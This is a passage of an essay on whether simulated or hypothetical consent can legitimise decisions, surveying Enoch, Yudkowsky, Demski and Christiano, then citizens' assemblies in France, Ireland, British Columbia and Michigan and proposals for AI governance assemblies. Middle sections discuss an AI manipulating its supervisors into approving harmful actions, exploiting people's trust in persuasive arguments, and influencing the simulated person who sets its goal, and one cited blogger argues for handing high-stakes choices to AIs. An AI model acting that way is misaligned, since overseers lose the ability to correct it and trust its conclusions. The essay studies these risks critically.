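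One of two worries about hypothetical consent that Enoch (2017) distinguishes in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* is that consent is a power that has no effect until someone uses it. Car owners can lend a friend their car by saying yes, but not merely by being the kind of person who would have said yes. Enoch compares appealing to hypothetical consent to telling a thirsty person that there would have been water in other circumstances.

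The other worry is that the reasons for consenting do all the work. Enoch calls this the Transitivity Argument, which in outline runs:

1. A result, such as a government's right to rule, holds because people would consent to it.
2. People would consent because of certain underlying reasons.
3. If one thing holds because of a second, and the second because of a third, then the first holds because of the third.
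4. The result therefore holds because of the underlying reasons.
5. The hypothetical consent therefore does nothing to justify the result.

Suppose a simulated South Korean public would agree to finish the reactors because the country needs the electricity. If that is a good reason, the government can give it directly and opponents can dispute it. The predicted agreement may be evidence that the reason is good, but on this argument it has no further role.

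#### Why the patient's faith matters to a doctor who rejects it

Enoch thinks hypothetical consent can still matter sometimes, and uses medical cases to show how. Two unconscious patients need blood transfusions, and both would refuse if they were awake. One is terrified of needles but regards the fear as an affliction. The other is a Christian Scientist whose religion forbids the treatment and is central to her sense of who she is. Giving her the transfusion seems much worse than giving it to the first patient, even to a doctor who thinks her religion is mistaken.

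The doctor holds back because the commitment is the patient's own. The doctor rejects the religious doctrine behind it, and the same rule from a different faith would matter just as much. The Transitivity Argument therefore fails here, because the patient's reasons for refusing are religious but the doctor's reason for respecting her refusal is her autonomy.

According to Enoch, consent protects people from alienation, meaning a life at odds with their deepest commitments, and gives them sovereignty, meaning the last say over what is theirs to decide. He illustrates sovereignty with a daughter who refuses to pass him the salt because she worries about his health. Eating less salt would not conflict with his deepest commitments, but he has asked for it and the decision is his, even if he might have decided otherwise after more thought.

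Hypothetical consent can therefore protect people from alienation, but it cannot give them sovereignty. Enoch thinks politics involves both, especially sovereignty. A dictator who governed in line with everyone's deepest commitments would be better than one who ignored them, but would still be a dictator. He concludes that attempts to base political authority on hypothetical consent are "hopeless".

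#### What this means for a simulated public

If simulations became much more accurate, they could help protect people from alienation. A government could learn from one that its planned reservoir would flood graves that local people cared about more than any compensation. This information would matter even to officials who thought the attachment was irrational. But the simulation could not give those people the final say, because they would not have decided anything.

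No citizen can have the last say over a reactor, as Enoch can over his own salt, because the reactor belongs to nobody in particular. Political sovereignty therefore has to mean a share in the decision. People outside a human panel also lack this share, except through whatever control they have over the government that convened it. So Enoch's argument doesn't prove that a human panel has authority, but it does show that greater accuracy can't give authority to a simulated one.

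Sovereignty matters less when people cannot decide, which is why doctors may usually treat an unconscious patient. It also allows some emergency action. In Enoch's example, a rescuer holds back a stranger who is about to walk onto an unstable bridge, and the two share no language. This seems permissible while an interpreter is on the way, but once the interpreter has explained the danger, the rescuer needs some other justification to keep holding the stranger. Most people left out of a deliberation are conscious and can be reached, so a government can usually ask them.

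Yudkowsky accepts part of this. He says coherent extrapolated volition would have no moral authority, and that he would have no duty to change his opinions to match it. He also thinks that if someone has heard an argument and still disagrees, other people should drop the matter, and that nobody should believe a politician who claims to be carrying out a person's volition while that person protests. He would allow an AI to go further, partly because humanity might need "emergency first aid". But people who disagreed with such a system could not overrule it, so its lack of moral authority would give them little protection.

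Predicting what people would agree to is also different from identifying their deepest commitments. Enoch imagines a devout but weak-willed Christian Scientist who, if he were conscious and in danger of dying, would give in and ask for a transfusion. That prediction favours treating him, but his commitments count against it, and Enoch is unsure what the doctor should do. Yudkowsky's phrase about the people we wish we were suggests following the commitments, whereas a simulation tuned to reproduce real behaviour would follow the prediction. A simulation's builders have to choose between the two before it can represent him.

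### Trusting reflection because of how it went

If predicted agreement cannot justify a conclusion, the quality of the reasoning might still give people grounds to trust it. Demski, in *Legitimate Deliberation*, develops this idea as an alternative to coherent extrapolated volition, beginning with a precise notion of deference. Alice endorses Bob's opinion on a claim X if she would adopt it on learning what it was:

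P_Alice(X | P_Bob(X) = p) = p.

Here P_Alice and P_Bob are the probabilities that Alice and Bob give to X. If Alice thinks a reactor design is 40% likely to be safe, then learns that Bob puts the probability at 90%, endorsing him means moving to 90% herself. She can endorse him on engineering but not on ethics.

Sensible people don't endorse every belief they will ever hold, because people forget things and reason badly when they are drunk or exhausted. For this reason, a court may refuse to enforce a contract that someone signed while drunk. Alice can therefore look for the conditions that make a person's thinking worth adopting, and engineers can try to build AI systems that meet those conditions.

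One way to do this is to train an AI to predict which conclusions people would endorse, then have it search for the one they would endorse most. Demski thinks this would go wrong because people judge reasoning by imperfect signs. If they tend to trust arguments that are confident, detailed and well referenced, a powerful search would find the argument that combined those features most convincingly, which might be false. The harder the AI searched, the more likely it would be to find an argument that exploited this tendency. Choosing at random among several well-endorsed conclusions would be safer than always taking the top one.

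Demski proposes that an AI should aim for legitimacy, meaning the kind of reasoning people ought to endorse, and treat what they actually endorse as only an estimate of it. Such an AI has a reason to distrust a conclusion that people would accept only because the AI had manipulated them.

An AI that endorses all its own future beliefs would shut down today if it expected its human supervisors to train it tomorrow to think it should have done so. That is useful, but the same AI might plan to manipulate the supervisors into approving of something harmful tomorrow, and treat their expected approval as a good reason to do it now. Demski proposes training the AI to accept future feedback only if nobody has obtained it by manipulation or by taking over the means of giving it.

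Demski suspects that legitimacy has no simple definition, and lists dozens of signs of it, including valid logic, fair treatment of rival hypotheses, several independent arguments for the same conclusion, and a chance for the people concerned to object. People and AI systems would have to improve their understanding of legitimacy together. This works only if an AI that starts with a roughly correct idea of legitimacy tends to correct its mistakes rather than multiply them. Demski does not show that it would, and warns that an AI that avoided all but a few forms of manipulation could still be catastrophic.

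One reader of the essay replies that people also disagree about what makes reasoning legitimate, so the process could end in different places depending on whose idea of legitimate reasoning it started from. The target also leaves open who may decide. Good reasoning can make a conclusion worth adopting, but Estlund's objection that being right does not make anyone the boss applies to that conclusion as much as to an expert's.

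### Different starting points, different conclusions

There are good reasons to doubt that every reasonable version of idealised reflection would reach the same conclusions. If they all did, idealised reflection would be easier to defend, because it would matter little whose version a government used.

People usually hold values that conflict, and they can resolve the conflict in more than one way. Suppose someone believes that nobody should face a serious risk without agreeing to it, and that the country must have a reliable electricity supply. They then learn that every available power source puts some people at serious risk without their agreement. If they first think of a hospital without power, they may decide that some imposed risks are acceptable. If they first think of a family evacuated from near a power plant, they may decide that the country should live with blackouts. Both conclusions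 are consistent, and more reflection might strengthen whichever one they reached first.

The difference between a person and their idealised self adds to the problem. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer, who wants to hunt well and become chief, with a computer scientist, who wonders how a mathematical simulation will end. Yudkowsky accepts that a person might not be able to understand their extrapolated self, and that different possible futures would produce different extrapolated selves.

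He responds by measuring the disagreement. He calls the unpredictability of someone's future wishes "spread", and wants the AI to leave options open where spread is large. If the wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, he wants the project to fail visibly and safely. Designers of simulated panels could adopt this sensible rule by publishing only the conclusions that hold across different models, briefings and speaking orders, though someone would still have to choose which variations to try.

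The outcome also depends on whose wishes count. Yudkowsky would start with the wishes of all living humans and let their extrapolated majority decide whether to include anyone else, such as chimpanzees. He admits that if 80% of people formed one bloc and 20% another, the 80% might vote to disenfranchise the rest. He rejects a list of inalienable rights as protection because he thinks that if he wrote ten, he would get at least three wrong. His only safeguard is a "Last Judge", who might approve or reject the predicted outcome before the system started. The minority's protection would then depend on one person they had not chosen.

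Builders can also influence the result by starting again when they dislike it. Yudkowsky would allow them three attempts, which he equates to 1.6 bits (log₂ 3) of influence over the future, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely options. By the same measure, a convenor who ran a simulated panel a hundred times and published the most convenient result would have about 6.6 bits (log₂ 100) of influence.

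### When the AI can influence its own judges

In Christiano's scheme, the AI is rather like a convenor, because it works out what the modelled person would conclude and then acts on it. It also has an interest in what that conclusion is, since some conclusions would give it much easier goals than others.

Critics of the scheme noticed that this could let the AI influence the person whose judgement defines its goal. Before settling on a goal, a careful person in the simulation might well try to predict how the AI would behave if given it. If the AI would cooperate fully only with a goal that was trivially easy to satisfy, the person might foresee this and choose that goal. The AI would then have influenced the choice through the person's prediction alone, without sending anything into the simulation.

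One defence is to give the simulation no outside input and have the modelled person avoid reasoning about the AI. But the person would then have to write instructions for the AI without considering how it would respond. They might reasonably decide to lift these restrictions after learning enough to study the AI safely, but nobody outside the simulation could check whether they had learned enough.

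Another, simpler problem is that the AI would normally estimate the modelled person's answer without running the whole simulation. Any systematic error in the estimate would become an error in the AI's goal. Outsiders could not check the estimate against the full simulation's answer, because nobody would have produced that answer.

### Should society wait, or hand over the decisions?

Goldstein and Salib argue that society should keep using markets and democracy to manage even the distant future, and that supporters of the long reflection face a dilemma. An economy growing at 3% a year becomes more than 360 times larger in 200 years, so a society that wants to reflect for that long before it faces radical change would have to prevent even modest growth, and perhaps ban AI development and space settlement. But if society allows ordinary change while it debates, the proposal adds nothing to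 what liberal societies have done for centuries.

This choice leaves out a middle course. MacAskill wants to delay irreversible steps such as settling other stars, and an economy can grow a lot without them. But even a ban limited to settling space would need enforcing for centuries against anyone who stood to gain by breaking it. Whoever could enforce it would greatly influence how the reflection ended.

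Goldstein and Salib also consider leaving the reflection to a superintelligent AI, which might do millions of years' worth of human thinking in an hour. If its conclusions differed sharply from what people believed, society could impose them on everyone, which would be illiberal. Alternatively, the AI could propose policies and defend them in public like anyone else, but it might then persuade few people and change little. That would be a loss if the AI were right, but public debate would give people a chance to find its mistakes and leave them the final say that Enoch's argument requires.

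The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that society should let AI systems make most high-stakes choices, but only after it has strong evidence that they have no hidden motives, reason well about philosophy, change their values only for good reasons, and have already done well with less important decisions. The blogger thinks future AI systems could be wiser, more virtuous and much faster than people, and that humans left in charge would probably make terrible moral mistakes, as almost every past society did.

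These AI systems would follow the moral truth if they found one. If they concluded that there was none, they would act as a parliament of the moral views that people would hold after ideal reflection. If half of humanity would come to want the greatest total welfare, 30% would care only about benefits to particular people, and 20% would count an extra life as a gain only if it went well enough, the seats would be divided in those proportions. Allocating seats would therefore require the same kind of prediction as coherent extrapolated volition.

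The essay compares this handover to electing representatives. But voters can remove representatives, whereas a public that had given up control of the legal system might be unable to take it back. The essay also suggests that people have reason to want what they would want on reflection, since someone about to drink poison has a reason to stop even without knowing what is in the glass. That is true, and it explains why people should take good advice, but it does not give the adviser a right to enforce advice that people have heard and refused.

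The author's strongest reply to the charge of disenfranchising people is that most future minds will probably be digital, and that keeping humans in charge could leave nearly all of them without a say. One way to hand over power would be to give those minds political rights. But Goldstein and Salib point out that copying an AI is cheap and that its maker can shape its preferences, so under one vote per AI, whoever could afford the most computing power could effectively buy an election. Bentham's Bulldog would limit this risk by regulating who may create such AI systems, which would give the regulators great influence over the electorate.

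### If the deliberators are conscious

The same question about digital minds could arise inside the deliberation, because a model detailed enough to reflect as a person does might be a person. In his 2004 essay, Yudkowsky hoped an AI could avoid creating anyone, since people predict one another all the time without doing so. An AI might be 99% confident that 78% to 82% of humanity would agree to a proposition without modelling anyone closely enough to create a conscious mind. But a ban on conscious simulations could bias the results, and in particular might stop the AI from predicting what people would conclude about which simulations are conscious.

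The problem is more likely to arise in Christiano's scheme, because the AI's goal refers to a detailed model of a person who thinks for a very long time. If running the model were the only reliable way to learn what that person would conclude, the AI would have a strong reason to run it.

Simulating fifty years of life for each of eight billion people would produce 400 billion years of experience. Even a simulated panel the size of South Korea's, run a hundred times, would create 47,100 deliberators, each of whom would stop existing when its run ended. If each had only a 1% chance of being conscious, the expected number of conscious minds would be 471.

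#### Is it wrong to end them?

If a simulated copy of a person has existed for only a few seconds, a convenor could plausibly say that shutting it down harms nobody, because the original person is still alive. But after years of separate experience, the simulated person would have memories, friendships and plans that nobody outside the simulation shared. The original's survival would not preserve these, just as one twin's survival does not make up for the other's death.

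If the deliberators are conscious and want to continue, deleting them looks wrong for the same reasons that killing a person does. A convenor could also argue that they had good lives they would otherwise never have had, but parents give their children life and gain no right to end it. Saving the deliberators' exact state and pausing them would be less serious, perhaps more like putting them to sleep, if somebody eventually restarted them.

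Consent might make a difference if a volunteer agrees to the simulation before being copied, because the simulated person will remember agreeing. But people can withdraw from a medical trial after it starts, and they should be at least as free to reconsider a decision to die. Once the simulated person exists, the convenor can ask what they agree to instead of guessing.

The deliberators' answer would be worth little if the convenor had designed them to give it. In Jang and colleagues' experiments, adding one line to the prompt stopped agents from changing sides. Those agents were language-model personas, which may have no experiences, but the makers of a conscious deliberator might have just as much control over what it said about its own death.

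#### Do they have a claim on the outcome?

Conscious deliberators who chose rules for the world outside would bind other people but not themselves. If people should have a say in decisions because those decisions bind them, the deliberators have no right to govern the world outside.

Simulated people could still have a claim to a fair hearing after their simulation ends. People often care about what will happen after they die, and a promise to a dying person does not lapse at death. If a convenor persuaded simulated people to spend what felt like decades on a problem by promising to take their answer seriously, it would wrong them by throwing the answer away unread. The convenor could honour the promise by publishing the conclusion and responding to its arguments. A promise that the conclusion would bind the public is different, because the convenor can give away only authority it already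 has.

The deliberators have a much stronger claim over decisions about their own treatment, because those decisions affect them directly. Under Yudkowsky's plan, a simulated Fred would count only as evidence of what the real Fred wants, so the simulated Fred's wish to go on living after the exercise would have no weight of its own. Giving every simulated person a vote would let whoever ran the most copies win. Guaranteeing simulated people decent treatment would protect them without giving their creators extra votes.

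Such a guarantee might also improve the deliberation. People who expected to die when the debate ended would have a reason to prolong it, or to recommend rights for simulated minds whatever they thought of the arguments. The convenor could remove much of that pressure by promising beforehand that they would go on living regardless of what they concluded.

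## How a conclusion becomes a binding decision

Few of the bodies that have deliberated for an absent public could make law themselves. They handed their conclusions to someone who could, and who had usually said beforehand what would happen next. These commitments range from weak to strong:

| What the convenor promises | Example | Who can stop the conclusion | Who answers for the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
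| To listen to advice | European Citizens' Panel, 2026 | The convenor, by doing nothing | The convenor, if anyone asks |
| To reply | Irish Constitutional Convention, 2012–14 | The convenor, after giving an answer | The convenor |
| To forward proposals unfiltered | French climate convention, 2019–20 | The president, ministers and parliament | The president and parliament |
| To hold a referendum | British Columbia, 2004–05 | Voters, and whoever sets the wording and the threshold | Voters and the politicians who set the rules |
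| To give the conclusion direct force of law | Michigan's redistricting commission | Courts, or voters who change the constitution | The members, in hearings and in court but never at an election |

### Advice and replies

On 22 November 2026, about 150 randomly selected people from all 27 EU countries finished three months of work on how to strengthen democracy. They gave 23 recommendations to a vice-president of the European Commission, the EU's executive, after discussing AI, social media, political transparency and other subjects, according to the European Commission's *Commission welcomes European Citizens' Panel recommendations on Democratic Resilience*. The Commission proposes nearly all EU laws, which then need approval from the European Parliament and national governments. It can stop a recommendation by not acting on it, and the panellists can do little about that except complain.

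A duty to reply makes it harder for a government to leave an assembly's recommendations unanswered. When Ireland set up its Constitutional Convention in 2012, the government promised to respond to each report within four months and to give a timetable for a referendum on anything it accepted. The Convention, made up of 66 citizens, 33 politicians and a chair, voted narrowly to recommend lowering the voting age to 16. The government agreed to hold a referendum on the change. When it dropped the plan in 2015, campaigners could quote its public promise but had no way to enforce it.

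### A promise to apply no filter

In 2019, after months of protests that had begun over a fuel tax, France's president, Emmanuel Macron, went further by promising that the proposals of 150 citizens would go "without a filter" to parliament, to a referendum or straight into regulations. This Citizens' Convention for Climate had to find fair ways to cut France's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030.

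The convention made 149 proposals in June 2020. Macron rejected three within days, including a tax on dividends and a lower motorway speed limit. Ministers and parliament weakened many others. For example, the convention wanted to end domestic flights on routes where a train took less than four hours, but parliament's 2021 law set the limit at two and a half hours. Macron also planned a referendum on adding climate protection to the constitution, but dropped the plan when the two houses of parliament could not agree on the wording.

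Macron could keep his promise only for measures within his own powers. A French president can send a bill to parliament but cannot make parliament pass it unchanged, and members of parliament had made no such promise.

Estimates of how many of the proposals France adopted vary widely. In 2021 the French environmental news site Reporterre counted 53% as rejected and 37% as altered, which leaves 10% adopted intact. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, an essay that advocates government by lottery, puts the share implemented at over 60%.

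Much of the difference may come from how people count altered proposals. Whether the flight ban is a success, for example, depends on whether any ban counts or only the convention's version. Using Reporterre's figures, the implementation rate is 47% if every altered proposal counts as implemented and 10% if none does. The rate also depends on the date of the count, because some measures came into force after 2021, and on whether a measure counts when ministers announce it, when parliament passes it or when it takes effect.

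All these counts also treat proposals as equally important. A carbon label on food counts as much as a duty on owners to insulate their homes, though insulation would cut emissions far more. It would be more informative to measure what share of the expected emissions cuts the government delivered, but that would require an estimate of the cuts from each proposal. When the members met again in February 2021 to grade the government's response, they gave it an average of 3.3 out of 10.

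#### The end-of-life convention

The government made no such sweeping promise when it convened 184 citizens to discuss the end of life. Their convention sat for 27 days over nine sessions and heard more than 60 speakers, according to *Fin de vie* (2026) by CESE, the state advisory council that hosted both conventions. In April 2023 about three-quarters of the members who voted favoured legalising some form of help to die. They also wanted better palliative care throughout the country.

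Both ideas took more than three years to become law, and several people could have stopped them. An early election interrupted the government's first bill, and a later prime minister, François Bayrou, split it in two. Parliament finished the palliative care law in May 2026, as Alliance VITA's *Palliative Care* (2026) reports. Alliance VITA campaigns against assisted dying, the subject of the other bill.

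The National Assembly passed that bill on 15 July with 291 votes in favour. It covers adults with a life-threatening illness in an advanced or terminal phase that causes constant physical suffering. Psychological suffering alone does not qualify, according to the German broadcaster DW. The day before the vote, the French Prime Minister's office (2026) said in *Proposition de loi relative à la fin de vie* that the Prime Minister would refer parts of the bill to the Constitutional Council, partly because the Senate had examined it less thoroughly. The Council approved the whole bill on 14 August but added three clarifications, according to The Connexion's *France’s Constitutional Court approves assisted dying bill, highlights reservations*. Macron signed it five days later (Gutkind and Blackburn, 2026, *French President Emmanuel Macron signs assisted dying legislation into law*). It takes effect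 in 2027.

The convention that received the weaker promise had the clearer result, perhaps partly because parliament had one main question to settle instead of 149 proposals. But French polls had shown large majorities for assisted dying long before the convention met, so parliament might have passed a similar law without it. CESE presents the law as the outcome of a democratic process that included the convention, but CESE hosted the convention and so has an interest in saying this.

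### Referendums

A referendum gives outsiders the final say, which answers much of Lafont's complaint about blind deference. But the convenor keeps some control, because somebody has to write the question and decide how large a majority it needs.

British Columbia, in Canada, tried this first, after its voting system had produced some strange results. In 1996 the party with the most votes lost the election, and in 2001 the opposition won 42% of the vote but only two of 79 seats. Before taking office, the Liberal Party promised that a randomly selected assembly would review the system and that any change it recommended would go to a referendum. The British Columbia Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform had 160 members and a chair, who worked for eleven months, held 50 public hearings and received 1,603 written submissions, according to its report, *Making Every Vote Count* (2004).

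The members compared two alternatives and preferred the single transferable vote by 123 to 31. Under this system, voters rank candidates in districts with several seats, and any votes a candidate doesn't need pass to those voters' next choices. The members then voted 146 to 7 to recommend it to the province.

In May 2005, 57.69% of voters supported the electoral reform, including majorities in 77 of the 79 districts. The law required majorities in only 48 districts but also 60% of the total vote, so the result did not bind the government, according to Elections BC's *Chief Electoral Officer Announces Results of the Referendum on Electoral Reform* (2005). The 42% who voted no stopped the change, and the legislature is partly responsible because it had unanimously approved the referendum rules.

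Requiring more than a bare majority to change an electoral system is defensible, because a party could otherwise change the rules whenever it was briefly popular. A second vote in 2009 is also some evidence for the threshold, since support for the same system fell to 39.1%, according to the Legislative Assembly of British Columbia. But by then both sides had public money to campaign with, so the drop does not show that the first majority was a mistake.

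Comparing the votes inside these bodies with the referendums that followed shows how far apart members and outsiders can be:

| Body and proposal | Support among members who voted | Support in the referendum |
|---|---|---|
| British Columbia, new voting system | 95% | 57.7% in 2005 |
| Ontario, new voting system | 92% | 36.8% in 2007 |
| Ireland, same-sex marriage | 79% | 62.1% in 2015 |
| Ireland, abortion | 64% | 66.4% in 2018 |

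The members in Canada had spent months on a technical subject that most voters had hardly thought about. Irish voters were already familiar with marriage and abortion, and their votes were much closer to those of the members. Four cases are too few to establish a pattern, and the two Irish abortion figures come from votes on different questions. Members voted on whether to allow abortion without restriction as to reasons, while the public voted on removing a constitutional barrier to legalising it.

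#### When the government rewrites the question

Ireland's constitution can change only by referendum, so voters make the final decision, whatever the convenor promises. They approved the Convention's proposal for same-sex marriage, but on the same day 73% voted against its proposal to lower the minimum age for presidents. The government and parliament decide which proposals go to a referendum and how they are worded.

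A later Citizens' Assembly on gender equality recommended two changes to the constitution. One would extend the constitution's protection of the family to families not based on marriage. The other would replace a passage about women's duties in the home with an obligation on the state to take "reasonable measures" to support care at home and in the wider community.

The government's version of the family amendment kept the assembly's general idea but defined the wider family by "durable relationships", a phrase opponents called unclear. The care amendment moved further from the assembly's proposal. It covered only care that family members give each other, and said the state would "strive to support" it, a weaker commitment. A parliamentary committee had offered wording closer to the assembly's, but the government did not use it.

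In March 2024, 67.7% voted against the family amendment and 73.9% against the care amendment. Some disability campaigners opposed the care amendment because it promised too little, while other voters did not want the old wording changed. The result does not show how people would have voted on the assembly's own text. If the government said that the public had rejected the proposals, assembly members could reply that the public had never seen theirs. Putting the assembly's wording on the ballot, or publishing a reason for every departure from it, would make it much clearer who was to blame for a defeat.

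### Direct force of law

In Michigan, a commission chosen partly at random draws the electoral districts, and neither the governor nor the legislature can overrule its maps. A blog post, *Bagenstos on sortition in the Michigan Independent Citizens Redistricting Commission*, describes the commission as a "final decisionmaker". The commission's rules exclude political insiders, guarantee it money and its own lawyers, and require extensive public participation. *What Should Sortition Actually Be Used For?* adds that the commissioners are selected through three rounds of random draws.

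Courts can reject the commission's maps. In December 2023, federal judges ruled that the commission had relied too heavily on race in drawing 13 districts around Detroit, and it had to redraw them. Opponents of a map could therefore challenge it in court and win, though they could not vote the commissioners out.

The commission's authority came from a referendum in 2018, when 61% of voters put it in the state constitution. Michigan's voters approved a procedure without knowing what maps it would produce, whereas voters in British Columbia judged a conclusion their assembly had already reached. Approving a procedure is a real form of authorisation, and the commission's job is narrow enough for voters to have had a fair idea of the power they were giving it. They would have known much less about the consequences of giving a similar body power over taxes or nuclear energy.

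### Selective adoption

Weak links between a body's recommendations and the final decision allow a government to adopt the ones it already liked, ignore the rest and say it has listened to the people. This selective adoption, often called cherry-picking, makes the body look influential even when it has changed very little.

Suppose an assembly makes 20 recommendations, eight of which the government was already planning to carry out. If the government adopts those eight and two others, the adoption rate is 50%, but the assembly has changed the government's plans on only 10% of the list. If another government adopts only four of the 20, none of which it had planned, the rate is 20%, but the assembly has had twice as much effect. Neither Reporterre's count nor the more generous one can show this difference in effect, because both cover only what happened afterwards.

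Governments could publish their plans before the body reports, so that outsiders could see which decisions changed afterwards. This would be awkward for officials, who might publish vague plans to avoid committing themselves.

A government that adopts only some of an assembly's proposals can also produce a policy that no member wanted. An assembly might support a carbon tax only if poorer households receive payments. If the government introduced the tax without the payments, it could say it had adopted half the recommendations, even though most members might have preferred no tax at all. Assemblies can reduce this risk by voting on packages and stating which proposals depend on each other.

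A better protection is a promise that the convenor makes before it knows the conclusion. British Columbia's government had to hold the referendum whether or not it liked the proposed system, and Moon had promised to accept the Shin-Kori panel's answer. But convenors are most willing to make such promises when they can accept any likely result, so the choice of question matters as much as the promise.

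### Why the question can matter more than the link

Suppose a mayor must decide whether a street should have more parking, a bus lane or trees. The mayor strongly opposes more parking but would accept either of the others, so a binding vote between the bus lane and the trees poses no risk to the mayor. An advisory vote on all three could be much more uncomfortable, because the public might see a large majority for parking and demand to know why it isn't happening. Although the advisory vote wouldn't oblige the mayor to act, it could give residents more influence than the binding one.

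British Columbia's assembly had a strong link to a decision, because its proposal went to a referendum, but its question was narrow. Its terms limited it to how ballots turn into seats, and its proposal had to fit the existing parliamentary system. People at the hearings also raised falling turnout, how parties choose their candidates, and the representation of women, minorities and indigenous peoples. The assembly listed these concerns but made no recommendations on them because they were outside its mandate. The referendum could therefore have changed the voting system but not addressed the other problems.

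The French climate convention had far more freedom over methods, but the government had already set the target of cutting emissions by 40%. The members' task did not include deciding whether 40% was too little or too much, though that choice affected the burden on the public more than many of the 149 proposals did.

Narrow questions also have advantages. The assembly in British Columbia could master its subject and give voters a single proposal to accept or reject, while the French convention had a broad question and produced a long list of proposals from which politicians could pick. A convenor that chooses the question does not always get the answer it expects. Many Irish politicians had avoided the issue of abortion for years, and the assembly they convened recommended more liberal rules than most of them had been willing to propose.

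Letting citizens choose the topic, as some permanent citizens' councils do, would remove some of the convenor's control. A one-off assembly could at least have the right to say that it was asked the wrong question and to receive a public reply.

### Decisions about AI without a common government

South Korea's government could promise to finish or abandon two reactors because it had the power to do either. For decisions about AI, often no convenor has power over everyone affected. Companies in the United States and China build most of the leading models, but people everywhere use them, and a serious accident could harm people far from either country.

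A clear public preference on AI has not determined American policy. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, compares five national polls in which 55% to 77% of adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down, but the Trump administration rejected a slowdown.

The United Nations is the obvious body to convene a wider public, but it has little power to enforce a conclusion. In August 2025 its General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Stokel-Walker (2026) explains in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* that their job is to assess evidence and build agreement between countries. The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign with several dozen supporting organisations, wants community assemblies and global citizen deliberation to feed into international AI governance, though at present their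 conclusions would only be advice.

One Project's *How to Make AI* goes much further and asks for citizens' assemblies with "real authority to set binding goals and constraints". A national government could grant that authority over companies in its own territory. A global assembly would need a treaty, and the governments that signed it would still have to enforce it.

### A global assembly on the pace of AI

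Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, think an assembly could help without any power to coerce. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) suggested a global assembly alongside local ones. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, September 2026) applied the idea to how fast companies should develop the most powerful systems. Landemore and Tang want the assembly to reflect the diversity of humanity and be independent of AI companies and national governments.

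Landemore and Tang's argument starts with two linked races. Companies fear losing to one another, and the American and Chinese governments fear losing to each other. American companies and officials then cite China as a reason not to accept binding rules. Landemore and Tang compare both races to a "stag hunt", which they take from Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can share a stag if they all stay at their posts, but each will leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, only if he thinks another hunter will leave.

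Invented numbers show how this works for two countries, where a higher score is better:

| | The rival slows down | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Your country slows down** | 4 | 0 |
| **Your country races** | 3 | 2 |

If *p* is the probability that the rival slows down, slowing down is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Slowing down is therefore better when *p* is more than two-thirds. Nobody needs to punish racing if each country can become confident enough that the other will slow down.

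Landemore and Tang say this confidence requires verification and a witness that all sides trust. Anthropic and OpenAI have pledged to let independent evaluators examine their systems with access like an employee's. But if the companies hire the evaluators and set the risk thresholds themselves, the findings will not reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. An assembly could help by setting the thresholds independently of the competitors.

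#### What force its conclusions would have

In that argument, an assembly would gain influence by making promises believable. Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, published a month earlier, describes in more detail the force of a related project, a proposed global constitution for AI developed in three stages. AI companies would first use their chatbots to consult hundreds of millions of people and draft a text within months. People would then debate the draft online with AI facilitators. Finally, local and national assemblies, combined with referendums where possible, would feed into a global assembly that could approve, change or replace the draft.

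Landemore compares the constitution's force to that of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court could enforce but which governments and campaigners cite against those who violate it. Countries that refused to take part would lose diplomatic credibility and might lose access to joint safety research or favourable deals on computer chips. She admits that many countries break the Declaration every day, but argues that a common standard is better than none.

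#### Objections

The stag hunt assumes that a shared slowdown is worth more than a lead. If racing while the rival slows down is worth 5 in the table instead of 3, racing is better whatever the rival does. Trust then makes no difference, and only penalties or a change in what governments value can help. President Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI, wins" (quoted by Hendrix) suggests that at least one government sees the race this way. Landemore and Tang answer that a lead is worth little if it might ruin everyone, including the leader. If they are right, persuading governments of the danger matters at least as much as building trust between them.

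Membership is another difficulty. A 1,000-person assembly chosen in proportion to world population would have about 42 American and 170 Chinese members. American voters might see no reason to follow its decisions, and Chinese members might not feel free to contradict their government. Equal numbers from the two countries could make both governments more willing to listen, but would give each American about four times as much weight as each Chinese person.

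The Declaration is also a poor model for a problem this urgent. The UN adopted it in 1948, but the two treaties that made most of its principles legally binding took effect only in 1976. Landemore proposes starting with chatbots because the world may not have years to spare, so it may not have decades to wait for a norm to gain authority. Withholding chips would take effect faster, but American companies design most of the advanced ones, so the threat would be weakest against the United States, one of the two countries that most need to cooperate.

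The fast first stage also has problems. Landemore cites an *Economist* investigation which found that AI models' values are often more extreme than those of the average person in the 88 countries it compared them with. She concedes that a text based on an unrepresentative share of humanity would have limited legitimacy, but notes that early democratic constitutions excluded women until later generations corrected them. Those generations could use parliaments and courts to do this, whereas a global AI constitution would start with neither. A premature text could also do harm if governments treated it as the final authority on dangers that few people yet understood. Landemore intends her later stages to prevent this, but nobody would be obliged to hold them.

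An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University criticises the wider focus on temporary, randomly selected bodies and argues that research should instead examine enduring democratic publics and how they shape collective behaviour. Unions, parties and campaign groups would still exist a year after a global assembly on AI had ended, and could keep pressing governments to act. An assembly could give these groups something to campaign for, but it could hardly replace them.

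### Assemblies that AI companies run

AI companies control their own products, so they could already bind themselves to a public decision. In the experiments Landemore describes, they have mostly asked the public for advice instead.

Meta, which owns Facebook, held a Community Forum in 2022 with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy. Nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries deliberated online in small groups about harassment in Meta's virtual reality platform. Forums in 2023 and 2024 each drew over 1,000 people to discuss generative AI, including how open chatbots should be with users and how long companies should keep data. Meta convened the forums about its own products and remained free to ignore the results. Landemore describes the AI forums as one-off pilots that measured sentiment, and she does not credit them with changing any particular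 product.

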